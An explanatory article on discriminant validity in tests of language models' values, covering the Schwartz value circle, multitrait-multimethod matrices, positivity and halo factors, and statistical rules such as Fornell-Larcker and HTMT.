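# Discriminant validity in measuring the values of language models

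## What it means for a test to tell values apart

A test has discriminant validity when its scores for different qualities are as distinct as the theory of those qualities requires. Psychologists developed the idea for questionnaires that people fill in. It now also matters for large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, because researchers test the values of these models. A value here is a broad goal that a respondent treats as important, such as security or benevolence, and a typical test gives a separate score for each of several values.

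Suppose a model scores high on benevolence, universalism and security. It may favour helping the people close to it, care about humanity at large, and prefer safety and order. Or it may have a single tendency that raises all three scores, such as agreeing with anything that sounds nice or picking high numbers on any scale. The three scores look the same either way. But if a single tendency produced them, the security score carries no information about security in particular and gives no basis for predicting how the model will treat a question of safety.

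### The Schwartz circle

To decide whether scores are too similar, one first needs to know how similar they ought to be. Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues (2026), in *GYROval*, surveyed fourteen tests of value or cultural orientation for language models, and several of these build on the work of the psychologist Shalom Schwartz. In *A Proposal for Measuring Value Orientations across Nations* (2003), Schwartz distinguishes ten values and arranges them in a circle. In order, they are:

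- Self-direction: independent thought and action.
- Stimulation: excitement, novelty and challenge.
- Hedonism: pleasure for oneself.
- Achievement: personal success through showing competence.
- Power: status, and control over people and resources.
- Security: safety and stability of society, relationships and self.
- Conformity: holding back impulses that might upset others or break social norms.
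- Tradition: respect for the customs of one's culture or religion.
- Benevolence: the welfare of the people one is often in contact with.
- Universalism: tolerance and protection for all people and for nature.

After universalism, the circle returns to self-direction. Neighbouring values have compatible motives, and values on opposite sides conflict. For example, seeking success for oneself tends to get in the way of helping others but fits well with seeking status. Two axes summarise the arrangement. One runs from self-transcendence (universalism and benevolence) to self-enhancement (power and achievement). The other runs from openness to change (self-direction and stimulation) to conservation (security, conformity and tradition). Hedonism shares elements of both openness to change and self-enhancement.

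Schwartz therefore expects neighbouring values to correlate positively across respondents and opposite ones negatively. (A respondent is whatever receives a score: a person, a model, or a model playing one persona.) Values can be distinct and still correlate. Schwartz explains in *Basic Human Values* that power and achievement both concern social esteem, but achievement is about performing well in concrete situations, while power is about holding a dominant position. When Israeli students filled in two value questionnaires, power on one correlated at about +.4 with achievement on the other, and at −.18 or −.40 with benevolence, depending on which questionnaire measured which value. A correlation of zero between power and achievement would have counted against the theory.

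The circle also helps interpret the scores of the model that rated high on benevolence, universalism and security. Benevolence and universalism are neighbours on the circle, so a respondent who cares about one will often care about the other. Security is four steps from universalism, out of a possible five, and among the Israeli students the two correlated at −.23 and −.33. If models that scored higher on security also tended to score higher on universalism, the circle would not explain it.

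These negative correlations show up clearly only after researchers correct for differences in how people use the rating scale. Some people rate nearly everything as important and others use the middle of the scale, so Schwartz recommends subtracting each person's average rating, which researchers call centring, and studying relative priorities. Centring weakens positive correlations and strengthens negative ones. Borg and Bardi (2016), in *Should ratings of the importance of personal values be centered?*, found that without centring, 98% of the correlations between the ten values were positive among 54,673 Europeans, with a mean of +.27.

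Part of that change is arithmetic. Centring produces roughly ipsative scores, which sum to a constant for each respondent, so one can rise only if another falls. If ten such scores vary by equal amounts, their average correlation has to be −1/9, or about −.11, even when respondents answer at random. A few negative correlations in centred data are therefore weak evidence that a test separates values. Centring also removes each respondent's average rating, which may carry information. Borg and Bardi argue that people with high averages may be more guided by values in general, and they found that the average rating correlated at .22 with having a sense of direction in life.

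### How researchers obtain a value score

The most familiar method is a rating questionnaire. Respondents to Schwartz's Portrait Values Questionnaire read short descriptions of people, such as someone who wants to be rich and own expensive things, and rate on a six-point scale how much each person is like them. The score for a value is the average rating of its items. In the older Schwartz Value Survey, respondents rate 56 or 57 named values as guiding principles in their lives, from −1 (opposed to my values) to 7 (of supreme importance).

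Other researchers make the respondent choose. In *Knowing But Not Doing* (2026), people and models picked actions in concrete scenarios. The score for a value is how often the respondent picked the action tied to it, minus the 10% expected from random picking. Dilemmas with two options work in a similar way. Choosing forces a trade-off, whereas a respondent using a rating scale can rate every value as important.

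Finally, a respondent can write a free answer, and a person or software then judges which values the text expresses. This format is closest to how people use a chatbot, but the result depends on the judge as well as the respondent.

These methods can disagree about the same model in the same situation. In an example from *STONIC* (Chetvergov, Ukolov and colleagues, 2026), the model GLM-4.7 rated five possible responses to a situation one at a time and gave the highest rating to one about support and financial advice. When it chose between pairs of responses, a different one won all eight of its comparisons (four rivals, each in both orders). Its free-text answer was about legal options, safety and regaining control. Chetvergov and colleagues decline to average the three results. On their view, a rating shows what a model endorses in isolation, a choice shows what it prefers in that conflict,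 and a label on free text shows what that scorer found in it.

### Reliability and validity

A construct is what a test is meant to measure, and nobody can observe it directly. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, uses mathematics as an example. Users care whether a model can do mathematics, not how it does on one particular set of problems. Construct validity is the degree to which a test's score reflects its construct. Tests of values must also infer a construct from scores, but they have no answer key.

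Reliability is a weaker requirement than validity. A score is reliable if it reflects something systematic rather than noise, so that it comes out similar on a second occasion or across the items of a scale. The usual statistic for agreement among items is Cronbach's alpha, which rises with the number of items and the average correlation between them. Yet Didenko and colleagues found statistics on repeatability in only three of the fourteen studies they surveyed.

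But a perfectly reliable test can fail completely to separate values. Imagine three models that ignore the content of a questionnaire. One answers 5 to every item, another 4, the third 3. Within each scale the items agree perfectly, so alpha is 1 for all ten values, and a second run gives identical scores. Every value also correlates at exactly 1 with every other value. The test has measured one thing ten times, very precisely. This is not so far-fetched: Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, found that 5 of their 56 models gave one and the same answer to every item of a 300-item inventory. (That was a personality inventory, so it bears on value tests only by inference.)

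Poor reliability causes the opposite trouble, because noise pulls correlations towards zero. In the standard model of measurement error,

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of the first score × reliability of the second).

Two scales that measure exactly the same thing, each with a reliability of .5, will correlate at only .5. A reader might well conclude that the scales measure two related but separate values.

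The 21-item version of Schwartz's questionnaire used in the European Social Survey had trouble separating power from achievement. In *Do we have to combine Values in the Schwartz' Human Values Scale?*, Knoppen and Saris (2009) report that in the British data the two power items correlated at .31 with each other but at .41 to .44 with the achievement items. In a statistical model that allows for measurement error, power and achievement become nearly indistinguishable. Knoppen and Saris attribute this to the choice of power items rather than to the values themselves, because wanting to be rich is not quite the same as wanting to be in charge. A failure of discriminant validity is always specific to a test and its respondents, so it does not prove that the constructs are identical.

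Checking whether a test tells values apart takes more than one method. Convergent validity is agreement between different methods that measure the same value. For example, a model that rates benevolence highly should also choose benevolent actions. Discriminant validity requires scores for different values, such as benevolence and power, to be as distinct as the theory requires. Method variance is variation in scores that comes from the method rather than the value being measured, as when a model habitually uses the top of rating scales. It can make different values look alike within one questionnaire, or the same value look different across two. The multitrait-multimethod matrix, which the psychologists Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske introduced in 1959, is a table of correlations for checking convergent validity, discriminant validity and method variance together.

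### Four reasons why value scores rise together

Some values really are related. Benevolence and universalism, for example, both concern the welfare of others, so a test that showed no link between them would be suspect.

Another possibility is a positivity factor. This is a shared factor, meaning a single source of variation that moves many scores together, and it raises scores on whatever is seen as good and lowers them on whatever is seen as bad. It may come from socially desirable responding, which means choosing answers because they make a good impression. Measures of values are especially prone to this because Schwartz defines values as desirable goals, so most items sound good.

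A response bias is a tendency to answer toward one end of the scale, or to pick one option, regardless of the item's content. It can affect a table of scores in much the same way as positivity, which does depend on content. For example, a respondent who favors whatever sounds good will identify with the person in "Helping people matters to her" but not the person in "Helping people does not matter to her". A respondent biased toward high numbers will give both a high rating. In a forced choice, the equivalent bias is to keep picking option A after the options are swapped.

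Psychologists call an item forward-keyed when agreement means more of the trait and reverse-keyed when agreement means less of it. A balanced mix of the two exposes response bias but not positivity, because an answer that follows the pleasant side of each statement flips with the wording just as a sincere answer does. Meyer and colleagues acknowledge that, in their own method, social desirability would appear in the part of the score assigned to the trait rather than the part assigned to bias. The 21 portraits in the European Social Survey do not allow even the check for response bias, because each describes a person who holds the value in question.

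Centring has a similar limitation. It removes a uniform preference for high numbers, but if a preference for values that sound good raises benevolence and universalism and lowers power, that pattern remains and looks just like Schwartz's axis from self-transcendence to self-enhancement. His other axis, from openness to change to conservation, probably offers a better test. Self-direction and security both sound good, so this preference should raise both, whereas Schwartz expects respondents who give one a higher priority to give the other a lower one.

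The fourth explanation is the scoring procedure. A language model that labels free text may mislabel one value as another. In *Which Values Do LLMs Confuse?*, Chetvergov, Ukolov and colleagues (2026) had 20 models name the main value in each of 1,000 short Russian texts. The models labelled 29.5% of the universalism texts as benevolence, but only 2.9% of the benevolence texts as universalism. With this kind of error, a respondent who writes about equal rights for everyone can be scored as valuing kindness to friends and family, so the benevolence score partly measures universalism because of the scorer rather than the respondent.

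All four can operate in the same data. A correlation of .6 between benevolence and universalism might come partly from a real relation, partly from positivity and partly from confused scoring, and we can't tell from the correlation alone how much each contributes.

### Many models, or one model in many personas

Calculating a correlation between scores requires a set of respondents. A model with high scores on benevolence, universalism and security supplies only one profile, so we can't tell whether its three scores are three separate findings until we compare it with other respondents. Researchers studying people draw a sample from a population, but *Improving LLM Leaderboards with Psychometrical Methodology* (2025) points out that it is hard even to define the population of language models.

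One solution is to treat each model as a respondent. Meyer and colleagues did this with their 56 models, and Plisiecki, Siudaj and colleagues (2026) did it with 50 in *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses*. The correlations then describe how models differ, which depends on their size, training data and later tuning. The alternative is to have one model answer as many different personas, such as a nurse, a soldier and a banker. Only the description in the prompt changes, so the correlations reflect what the model has learned about how values go together in people, as well as which personas the researcher wrote.

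The two can give opposite answers. Suppose two models each play a saint and a tycoon, with scores from 1 to 6:

| Respondent | Benevolence | Power |
|---|---|---|
| Model X as saint | 6 | 2 |
| Model X as tycoon | 2 | 6 |
| Model Y as saint | 5 | 1 |
| Model Y as tycoon | 1 | 5 |

Within each model, benevolence and power are perfectly negatively correlated, as expected from their positions on the circle. But the average scores are 4 and 4 for model X and 3 and 3 for model Y, so the model that scores higher on one value also scores higher on the other. Two models are too few to establish a correlation, but more models with the same pattern would show a positive one. Model X may simply tend to choose higher numbers. Pooling all four rows gives a strong negative correlation, which hides the difference between the models. *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (2026) avoids this by reporting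 within-model and between-model effects separately.

Personas can also create a shared factor. In *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026), which used questionnaires about work rather than values, models treated a persona as a single direction and applied it across items that people treat as separate constructs. A persona who was a good employee therefore scored well on everything. If models answer value tests the same way, a benevolent persona would also score high on security only because both values sound good.

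The right set of respondents depends on the question. Meyer and colleagues prefer models in their default state because most users encounter them that way. They also acknowledge that nobody has settled what counts as one individual among models. They counted two sizes of the same Llama model as two respondents because each was trained separately, though one could argue that the two aren't fully independent.

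## The multitrait-multimethod matrix and how to read it

A multitrait-multimethod matrix is a table of correlations between scores. To build one, researchers score each respondent on several values by at least two methods, then correlate every score with every other. Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, argue that judging discriminant validity requires more than one trait and more than one method, because every score reflects both a trait and the method used to measure it. They use "trait" to mean a lasting quality on which respondents differ, which here can be a value. With only one method, a high correlation between benevolence and security could come from the values themselves or from the shared method.

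### Four kinds of entry and four criteria

Suppose researchers score benevolence and power once by rating questionnaire and once by forced choice. That makes four scores, and the table has four kinds of entry:

- Same value, same method: the reliability of a score, for example questionnaire benevolence on two separate runs.
- Different values, same method: questionnaire benevolence with questionnaire power.
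- Same value, different methods: questionnaire benevolence with forced-choice benevolence. These entries form what Campbell and Fiske call the validity diagonal.
- Different values, different methods: questionnaire benevolence with forced-choice power.

In the literature these go by names built from "mono" (same) and "hetero" (different), so the last kind is a heterotrait-heteromethod correlation. Campbell and Fiske then set four criteria, in this order:

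1. Scores for the same value by different methods should correlate clearly above zero, and strongly enough to be worth pursuing.
2. Each of those correlations should be higher than any correlation between either score and a score that shares neither its value nor its method.
3. It should also be higher than the correlations between different values measured by the same method.
4. The pattern of correlations among the values should be the same in every part of the table. If benevolence goes with universalism more than with security on the questionnaire, it should do so in forced choices and across the two methods too.

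Meeting the first criterion is evidence of convergent validity, and the others concern discriminant validity. Campbell and Fiske admit that the second may seem too obvious to state, but they found that published tests often failed it. The third is harder to meet, and they thought failing it was probably typical in research on individual differences.

Schwartz expects opposite values to correlate negatively, so any positive correlation between two methods measuring the same value will exceed the expected correlation between opposite values. The comparisons are therefore demanding only for values that should be unrelated or close, such as power and achievement. For opposite values, the evidence for discriminant validity comes mostly from the pattern of correlations.

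### Courtesy, honesty, poise and school drive

One of the earliest matrices that Campbell and Fiske found in the literature uses data from 1934. Schoolchildren judged one another's character, and a word-association test was meant to measure the same qualities. Reliabilities are in parentheses.

| | Courtesy, peers | Honesty, peers | Poise, peers | Drive, peers | Courtesy, test | Honesty, test | Poise, test | Drive, test |
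|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Courtesy, peers | (.82) | | | | | | | |
| Honesty, peers | .74 | (.80) | | | | | | |
| Poise, peers | .63 | .65 | (.74) | | | | | |
| Drive, peers | .76 | .78 | .65 | (.89) | | | | |
| Courtesy, test | .13 | .14 | .10 | .14 | (.28) | | | |
| Honesty, test | .06 | .12 | .16 | .08 | .27 | (.38) | | |
| Poise, test | .01 | .08 | .10 | .02 | .19 | .37 | (.42) | |
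| Drive, test | .12 | .15 | .14 | .16 | .27 | .32 | .18 | (.36) |

The peer ratings, in the top left, are fairly reliable, from .74 to .89, but the different qualities correlate with one another almost as highly, from .63 to .78. Honesty correlates with school drive at .78, and its own reliability is only .80. Children who thought well of a classmate apparently did so in every respect, which psychologists call halo.

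The bottom-left block shows the correlations between the peer ratings and the test. The two scores correlate at .13 for courtesy, .12 for honesty, .10 for poise and .16 for school drive. Only the school drive correlation is higher than every other entry in its row and column of that block. The peers' ratings of poise predict the honesty score on the test (.16) better than their ratings of honesty do (.12). Campbell and Fiske conclude that the measures are almost totally invalid. A researcher with only the peer ratings would have seen high reliabilities and concluded that honest children work hard.

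Two methods can also agree fairly well without showing that they measure the intended trait. In another of their examples, with 166 people, peer ratings of intelligence correlated at .46 with an objective measure of intelligence. But the same ratings also correlated at .46 with an objective measure of effort, so they were no more a measure of intelligence than of effort.

Campbell and Fiske hoped for better results from data on 124 clinical psychology students, who had rated themselves and the three teammates they had lived with for six days. Assessment staff also rated the students. Thirteen of the 22 traits showed clear validity in all three pairings of self, teammate and staff ratings. Even in these data, students' ratings of their own assertiveness correlated more highly with teammates' ratings of their talkativeness (.48) than of their assertiveness (.46). Students also rated themselves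 so favourably that the range of self-ratings shrank considerably, which made agreement with other raters harder to find.

### What a positivity factor does to the matrix

All of this works well when the methods have little in common, but a positivity factor may affect several methods at once. The following invented example shows the effect.

Let every score be standardised, with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, and let it consist of

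score = *a* × value + *b* × positivity + noise.

The loadings *a* and *b* say how strongly the value and positivity affect the score. Suppose that the values are completely independent of one another and of positivity, and that both loadings are the same for every value. Two scores then correlate only through what they share, and for each shared source one multiplies the two loadings. With subscript 1 for the questionnaire and 2 for forced choice:

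- same value, different methods: *a*₁*a*₂ + *b*₁*b*₂
- different values, both from the questionnaire: *b*₁²
- different values, different methods: *b*₁*b*₂

The table works out three cases.

| Loadings | Same value, different methods | Different values, questionnaire | Different values, different methods | Share of agreement due to the value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value .6 in both; positivity .6 in the questionnaire only | .36 | .36 | 0 | 100% |
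| Value .6 in both; positivity .6 in both | .72 | .36 | .36 | 50% |
| Value .3 in both; positivity .7 in both | .58 | .49 | .49 | 16% |

When positivity affects only the questionnaire, the test fails, and the researcher gets a correct warning about the questionnaire. Questionnaire benevolence correlates at .36 with forced-choice benevolence, but it correlates just as highly with questionnaire security, which is unrelated to benevolence by construction.

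If positivity affects forced choices just as strongly, the test passes comfortably, .72 against .36, although it measures the values no better than before. The second method now has the same fault as the first, and half of the agreement between the methods comes from positivity.

With a value loading of .3, the value accounts for only 9% of the variance in each score and positivity for 49%. The inequalities still hold, with correlations of .58 against .49. A sample might not show this difference, because with 50 respondents a correlation of .58 has a 95% confidence interval from about .36 to .74.

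So passing the inequalities is weak evidence if both methods could share a positivity factor. It is more useful to look at how much the cross-method correlation for the same value exceeds the one for different values. This gap equals *a*₁*a*₂, which is .36, .36 and .09 in the three cases. Campbell and Fiske make a similar point without the algebra. If two methods share variance, every correlation between them rises, including the validity diagonal, but one can still judge how far the diagonal exceeds the other correlations. The gap equals *a*₁*a*₂ exactly only because the invented values are independent and positivity affects them all equally. Benevolence and universalism are related, so for them the gap would understate what the test measures.

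The shared part is also hard to identify. Campbell and Fiske discuss a test of mechanical and electrical knowledge with verbal and pictorial items. Another psychologist had attributed 61% of the test's systematic variance to one general factor. That factor might be real competence gained in workshops, but it might equally come from the multiple-choice format of both kinds of item, or from differences in how hard people tried. Campbell and Fiske say the factor will stay uninterpretable until someone adds methods that differ more and traits that are more independent. The same applies to a general factor in value scores. Separating it from the values would require a method that positivity affects less, such as choices between options that sound equally good.

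### How positivity can imitate the circle

In the invented example, positivity had the same effect on every value, but in practice it would probably lower scores on power. Suppose positivity loads at +.6 on benevolence, universalism, self-direction and security, and at −.6 on power and achievement, while the true correlation between any two values is still zero.

| Pair of values | What Schwartz expects | Correlation from positivity alone |
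|---|---|---|
| Benevolence and universalism | positive | +.36 |
| Power and achievement | positive | +.36 |
| Benevolence and power | negative | −.36 |
| Self-direction and security | negative | +.36 |

The correlation between benevolence and power is .6 × −.6 = −.36. Together with the two positive correlations above, it reproduces the axis from self-transcendence to self-enhancement without any underlying value structure. If positivity affects forced choices in the same way, the correlations have the same signs within that method and across methods, so the test also meets the requirement of a stable pattern.

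The axis from openness to conservation is the more informative check, because value theory and positivity predict correlations of opposite sign there. A clearly negative correlation between self-direction and security is hard to explain by positivity.

A positive correlation is less conclusive, because positivity can hide a real conflict between the two values. Suppose the values truly correlate at −.5 and each loads at .6 on its score. Their conflict then contributes .6 × .6 × −.5 = −.18 and positivity contributes +.36, so the researcher observes +.18.

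In centred data, a correlation near −.11 between self-direction and security would show very little, because centring alone can produce it. The check also requires both values to sound good to the respondents, which seems safe to assume for security but less so for tradition and conformity. If a model rates obedience as slightly bad and independence as good, positivity alone would produce a negative correlation. It would help to have people rate how desirable each item sounds before relying on the sign of the correlation.

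### Correcting for unreliability

Noise weakens some correlations more than others when one method is noisier than another. The standard correction is to divide the observed correlation by √(reliability of the first score × reliability of the second).

*Improving the Discriminant Validation of Multi-Item Scales* (Pieters, Baumgartner and Pieters, 2025) gives an example with two constructs that correlate at .80. Three items measure each construct, with loadings of .55, .75 and .95 for one and .70 for all three items of the other. The scale scores correlate at only .618. Their reliabilities are .804 and .742, and correcting for unreliability gives .618 / √(.804 × .742) = .80.

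The corrected correlation depends on accurate reliability estimates. Cronbach's alpha assumes that all items on a scale have equal loadings, and it underestimates reliability when they don't. Here it gives .785 instead of .804 for the uneven scale, which raises the corrected correlation to .81. This error is small, but worse estimates can push the corrected correlation above 1, as happened with some neighbouring values in the European Social Survey.

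Correcting for unreliability can also reverse a test's result. In the invented case where positivity affects only the questionnaire, value and positivity would both recur on a second run, so the questionnaire has a reliability of .36 + .36 = .72, and forced choice has .36. After correction, the same value correlates across methods at .71 and different values correlate within the questionnaire at .50, so the test that failed now passes. Part of the failure came from noise in the forced choices, a danger that Campbell and Fiske also point out.

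But the formula removes only random noise. When positivity affects both methods, both reliabilities are .72, so the formula raises the agreement from .72 to 1.00, even though half of that agreement still comes from positivity. Correction also doesn't fix a bad test. In the schoolchildren's matrix, it raises agreement on school drive from .16 to .28, but it also raises the correlation between honesty and school drive in the peer ratings from .78 to .92.

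Pieters and colleagues prefer confirmatory factor analysis. The researcher specifies which items measure which construct. Software then estimates the loadings and the correlations between constructs jointly, and checks whether the whole model fits the data. They argue that a correctly specified, well-fitting model is evidence that systematic error has not distorted the correlations. This seems too hopeful for positivity. If positivity raises all the items of a scale to the same degree, a model without a positivity factor can fit perfectly, because the effect of positivity becomes part of the estimated correlations between constructs.

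### Two rules for a single questionnaire

Few researchers collect data by more than one method. Rönkkö and Cho (2022), in *An Updated Guideline for Assessing Discriminant Validity*, reviewed articles published in three journals of organisational research from 2013 to 2016. Of the 105 articles that assessed discriminant validity, one used the multitrait-multimethod approach, and none treated discriminant validity as a matter of degree. Rönkkö and Cho's definition, which does not refer to methods, is that two measures have discriminant validity if their correlation, after correction for measurement error, is low enough to regard them as measuring distinct constructs.

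How low is low enough? The most popular answer is the Fornell-Larcker rule of 1981. It uses the average variance extracted (AVE), which is the mean of the squared standardised loadings of a construct's items:

AVE = (sum of squared loadings) / (number of items).

Two constructs pass if the square root of each construct's average variance extracted (AVE) is higher than the correlation between them. For the uneven scale in the example, AVE is (.55² + .75² + .95²) / 3 = .59, with a square root of .77. For the even scale, AVE is .49, with a square root of .70. Both square roots are below the correlation of .80, so the constructs fail.

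If all six items instead had loadings of .85, both square roots would be .85, and the same two constructs, still correlating at .80, would pass. The result therefore depends on how noisy the items are as well as how distinct the constructs are. Rönkkö and Cho object that the rule raises false alarms far too often. Pieters and colleagues note that the article proposing it has more than 70,000 citations and say that researchers should stop using the rule for this purpose. They propose a different comparison standard, congeneric reliability, which is the reliability of a whole scale whose items may have unequal loadings.

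The rule can also be too lenient. If positivity makes up 84% of the variance in each of two otherwise independent constructs, they correlate at .84, but they still pass the rule if their items are precise, with loadings of .9.

The heterotrait-monotrait ratio (HTMT) compares correlations between items directly:

The heterotrait-monotrait ratio (HTMT) is the average correlation between items of different constructs, divided by the geometric mean of the average correlation among items of the first construct and the average correlation among items of the second.

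In the same example, items of different constructs correlate at .42 on average. Items of the same construct correlate at .55 in the uneven scale and .49 in the even one. The ratio is .42 / √(.55 × .49), or .81. Researchers usually want it below .85 or .90, so the two constructs pass this test but fail the Fornell-Larcker rule on the same data. The correlation corrected with alpha is also .81, because the two measures are algebraically the same for standardised items. The ratio therefore has the same weakness when items differ in quality.

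It also averages correlations, so positive and negative correlations between the items of two scales can cancel and make the constructs look unrelated. That could easily happen with values. A later version works better with uneven items but requires every correlation to be positive, so it can't be used for values on opposite sides of Schwartz's circle.

Neither rule can detect positivity, because all the items come from one method. If each item loads at .5 on its value and .5 on positivity, items for the same value correlate at .50 and items for different values at .25. The ratio is .50, which looks reassuring, but positivity accounts for half of the correlation among the items in each scale.

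### Turning the criteria into statistical tests

The original criteria are also hard to apply reliably, because readers check the inequalities by eye. A large matrix contains hundreds of comparisons, and some will fail by chance. Marsh, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Throwing Out the Bathwater but Keeping the Baby*, keep the criteria but test them statistically. They fit a confirmatory factor analysis with, ideally, several items for every combination of trait and method, which gives correlations corrected for random error. Then they average the correlations of each kind and calculate the differences between the averages, with a standard error for each.

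Earlier models split scores into trait factors and method factors. Marsh and colleagues point out that the most faithful of these often fails to produce a usable solution, even on simulated data made to suit it. These models also usually assume that a method affects all traits uniformly. That matters for values, because a format might encourage positive answers about benevolence but have little effect on answers about stimulation. Marsh and colleagues' approach can test for such uneven effects.

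They also measured the stability of the pattern, using an index that earlier researchers had proposed. To compute it, one lists the correlations among the traits within one method, does the same for the other method, and correlates the two lists. The result for the schoolchildren's matrix is about .38, far from the 1 that a stable pattern would produce, but this figure is rough because it is based on only six pairs of traits.

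A fifth guideline compares the average correlation among traits from one method to the next. For the schoolchildren, it is .70 in the peer ratings and .27 in the word-association test. Most of that difference comes from the lower reliability of the word-association test, not from the peers being worse at telling the qualities apart. After correction for unreliability, the averages are about .86 and .75, so the word-association test hardly separated the qualities either.

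Marsh and colleagues demonstrate their procedure on 18,047 eighth-grade students in Australia, Hong Kong, Slovenia and the United States. The traits are self-concept, intrinsic motivation, extrinsic motivation, achievement and aspirations, and five school subjects take the place of methods. The same trait correlates across subjects at .43 on average. This is .28 higher than the average for different traits in different subjects, but only .04 higher than the average for different traits in the same subject. The .04 difference is small, but the sample is large enough to distinguish it from zero.

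The motivation items are self-reports with parallel wording, such as enjoying biology or enjoying chemistry, so school subjects are not methods in the sense of different ways to obtain a score. Marsh and colleagues deliberately use subjects in place of methods because they want to treat both dimensions of the table as meaningful. If one asks instead whether the subjects are distinct, the .04 becomes −.04. Campbell and Fiske had already remarked that a response habit one tester wants to remove may be the trait another wants to measure. Someone studying positivity could likewise treat it as the construct and the particular values as the nuisance.

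The data requirements are hard to meet for a matrix of language models' values. The minimum is two traits and two methods, but Marsh and colleagues recommend three or more of each, at least three items per factor, and more than 200 respondents. Meyer and colleagues studied 56 models, and Plisiecki and colleagues studied 50. Personas can easily raise the number, but 200 personas played by one model may not amount to 200 independent respondents. Campbell and Fiske add that all the correlations weaken when respondents are too similar, which is a risk if developers train their models toward similar values.

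Correcting for measurement error or using a larger sample does not solve the problem of shared positivity. In the invented case where it affects both methods equally, the corrected correlations are 1.00 for the same value and .50 for different values, so the measures still pass the test. A larger sample would only make that result more statistically certain.

### A proposal for language models

Sakhawat, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Coordinates of Capability*, propose evaluating language models with such a matrix. Software converts each answer into a point in a space. For political opinions, the space might have an economic axis and a social axis. The rows are alignment (how close the answers lie to a chosen reference point), pluralism (whether the model can present opposing views) and robustness (how little the answers move). The columns are a direct question, paraphrases of it, the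 same question in other languages, and the question asked while the model plays a persona.

Two of their nine measures show the idea. Paraphrase instability is the average distance between a model's answers to reworded questions and the centre of those answers:

instability = (1/*V*) × Σ distance(answer to paraphrase *v*, centre of all *V* answers).

Linguistic divergence is the average distance between the centres for different languages, divided by paraphrase instability. If the result is near 1, switching from English to Arabic, for example, moves the answers no more than rewording the English does, so the shift between languages means little.

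Sakhawat and colleagues show that nine existing measures, from separate lines of research, can be written as distances and ranges in a common space. They also collect earlier findings that wording, language and length of conversation change models' answers. The rest is a proposal, and they report no new data. Their matrix contains the names of measures where Campbell and Fiske's contains correlations. They write that an observed shift is the sum of a trait part, a method part and random error, but they don't estimate these parts for any model. They call their three underlying dimensions orthogonal, meaning independent, without testing this and despite citing a correlation of −.41 between political slant and pluralism.

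Some of the measures would also be awkward to correlate. Linguistic divergence has paraphrase instability in its denominator, so a model that is erratic under rewording gets a lower divergence score, other things being equal. The two measures might therefore correlate negatively across models just because of how divergence is calculated. Robustness is also an odd trait to include in such a matrix, because it consists of the effects of the methods in the columns.

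None of the rows is a value such as benevolence or security, but one could replace them with Schwartz's ten values and keep paraphrase and language as the methods. Low agreement between methods would then count against the scores, but high agreement would be much weaker evidence for them, because Campbell and Fiske count agreement between very similar methods as closer to reliability than to validity. A model that favours whatever sounds good in an English questionnaire will probably do so in a paraphrase, and quite possibly in French. This corresponds to the invented case where positivity affects both methods and the test passes at .72 against .36.

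Ratings, forced choices and scored free text differ more from one another than two wordings of a questionnaire do, so they are better choices for the methods in the matrix. Personas should be treated as respondents rather than methods, as in the personality matrix that researchers built by having one model answer as many personas.

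## What human studies found about halo and overlapping values

In 1920, the psychologist Edward Thorndike described halo as a tendency to think of a person as generally good or generally inferior. Halo can also affect self-ratings, because people have an overall impression of themselves. Most research on halo concerns personality and applies to values only by inference, but several studies have looked directly at overlap between values in Schwartz's questionnaires.

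### Why the Big Five correlate

Personality psychologists group narrower traits under five broad ones, the Big Five: extraversion, agreeableness, conscientiousness, neuroticism and openness. They found these by looking for a few factors that could account for the correlations among many questionnaire items, using methods that kept the factors uncorrelated. But researchers usually score people by adding up their answers to each trait's items, and these scores correlate with each other.

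Schimmack (2019), in *When personality psychologists are high*, reports correlations among the Big Five traits for an online sample that answered a 100-item questionnaire. Extraversion correlates with agreeableness at .27, for example, and agreeableness with conscientiousness at .20. Neuroticism correlates negatively with the other four traits, from −.13 to −.21. When neuroticism is reverse-scored as emotional stability, so that high scores are desirable on all five traits, all ten correlations are positive, with a mean of .17.

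In 1997 the psychologist John Digman analysed correlations of this kind and found two broader factors, now called alpha and beta. Alpha combines agreeableness, conscientiousness and low neuroticism, and beta combines extraversion and openness. Some psychologists took these for real traits and looked for a biological basis, such as serotonin for alpha.

Ashton and colleagues suggested a more mundane explanation for correlations between trait scales in 2009. Adventurousness, for instance, reflects both extraversion and openness. If a researcher counts it towards extraversion only, the extraversion scale will correlate with openness even if the two traits are unrelated. A real common cause should affect all the openness items, whereas this kind of overlap affects only a few.

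### The halo-alpha-beta model

Anusic, Schimmack and colleagues (2009), in *The nature and structure of correlations among Big Five ratings*, combined Thorndike's explanation with Digman's. In a simplified form of their model, a rating consists of

score = *a* × trait + *h* × rater's halo + noise,

and some of the traits share a source:

trait = *c* × alpha + a part specific to that trait.

Alpha affects agreeableness, conscientiousness and emotional stability, while beta affects extraversion and openness. Halo affects all five ratings directly. Because halo comes from the rater, while alpha and beta are characteristics of the person being rated, a second rater can help to tell them apart.

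Suppose, with invented numbers, that *a* is .7, *h* is .4 and *c* is .5. Agreeableness and conscientiousness then correlate at .7² × .5² + .4² = .28 when one rater scores both. The first term comes from alpha and the second from halo.

| Pair of traits | Same rater | Two raters with unrelated halos | Two raters who share a halo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreeableness and conscientiousness | .28 | .12 | .28 |
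| Agreeableness and openness | .16 | 0 | .16 |

If two raters' halos are unrelated, the correlation between one rater's agreeableness scores and the other's conscientiousness scores reflects only alpha. If both raters see the same people as generally good, the correlation stays as high as when one rater scores both traits. That would happen if some people really did have better personalities all round.

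Anusic and colleagues ran four multitrait-multimethod analyses with different raters as the methods. They found moderate agreement between raters on alpha and beta, but halo was mainly specific to each rater. So most of what makes one rater's scores rise together does not show up in another rater's scores for the same person.

Halo is still systematic, because people who judge one group of acquaintances favourably tend to judge quite different groups favourably too. A retest with the same rater would therefore reproduce much of the halo.

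The evidence for alpha and beta is weaker. Schimmack describes the published model as a compromise with a reviewer and says the team had trouble finding alpha in some datasets. The 2019 analysis drops both factors. Its model has five independent traits, a factor for evaluative bias (another name for halo) and a factor for agreeing regardless of content. Individual items can load on more than one trait.

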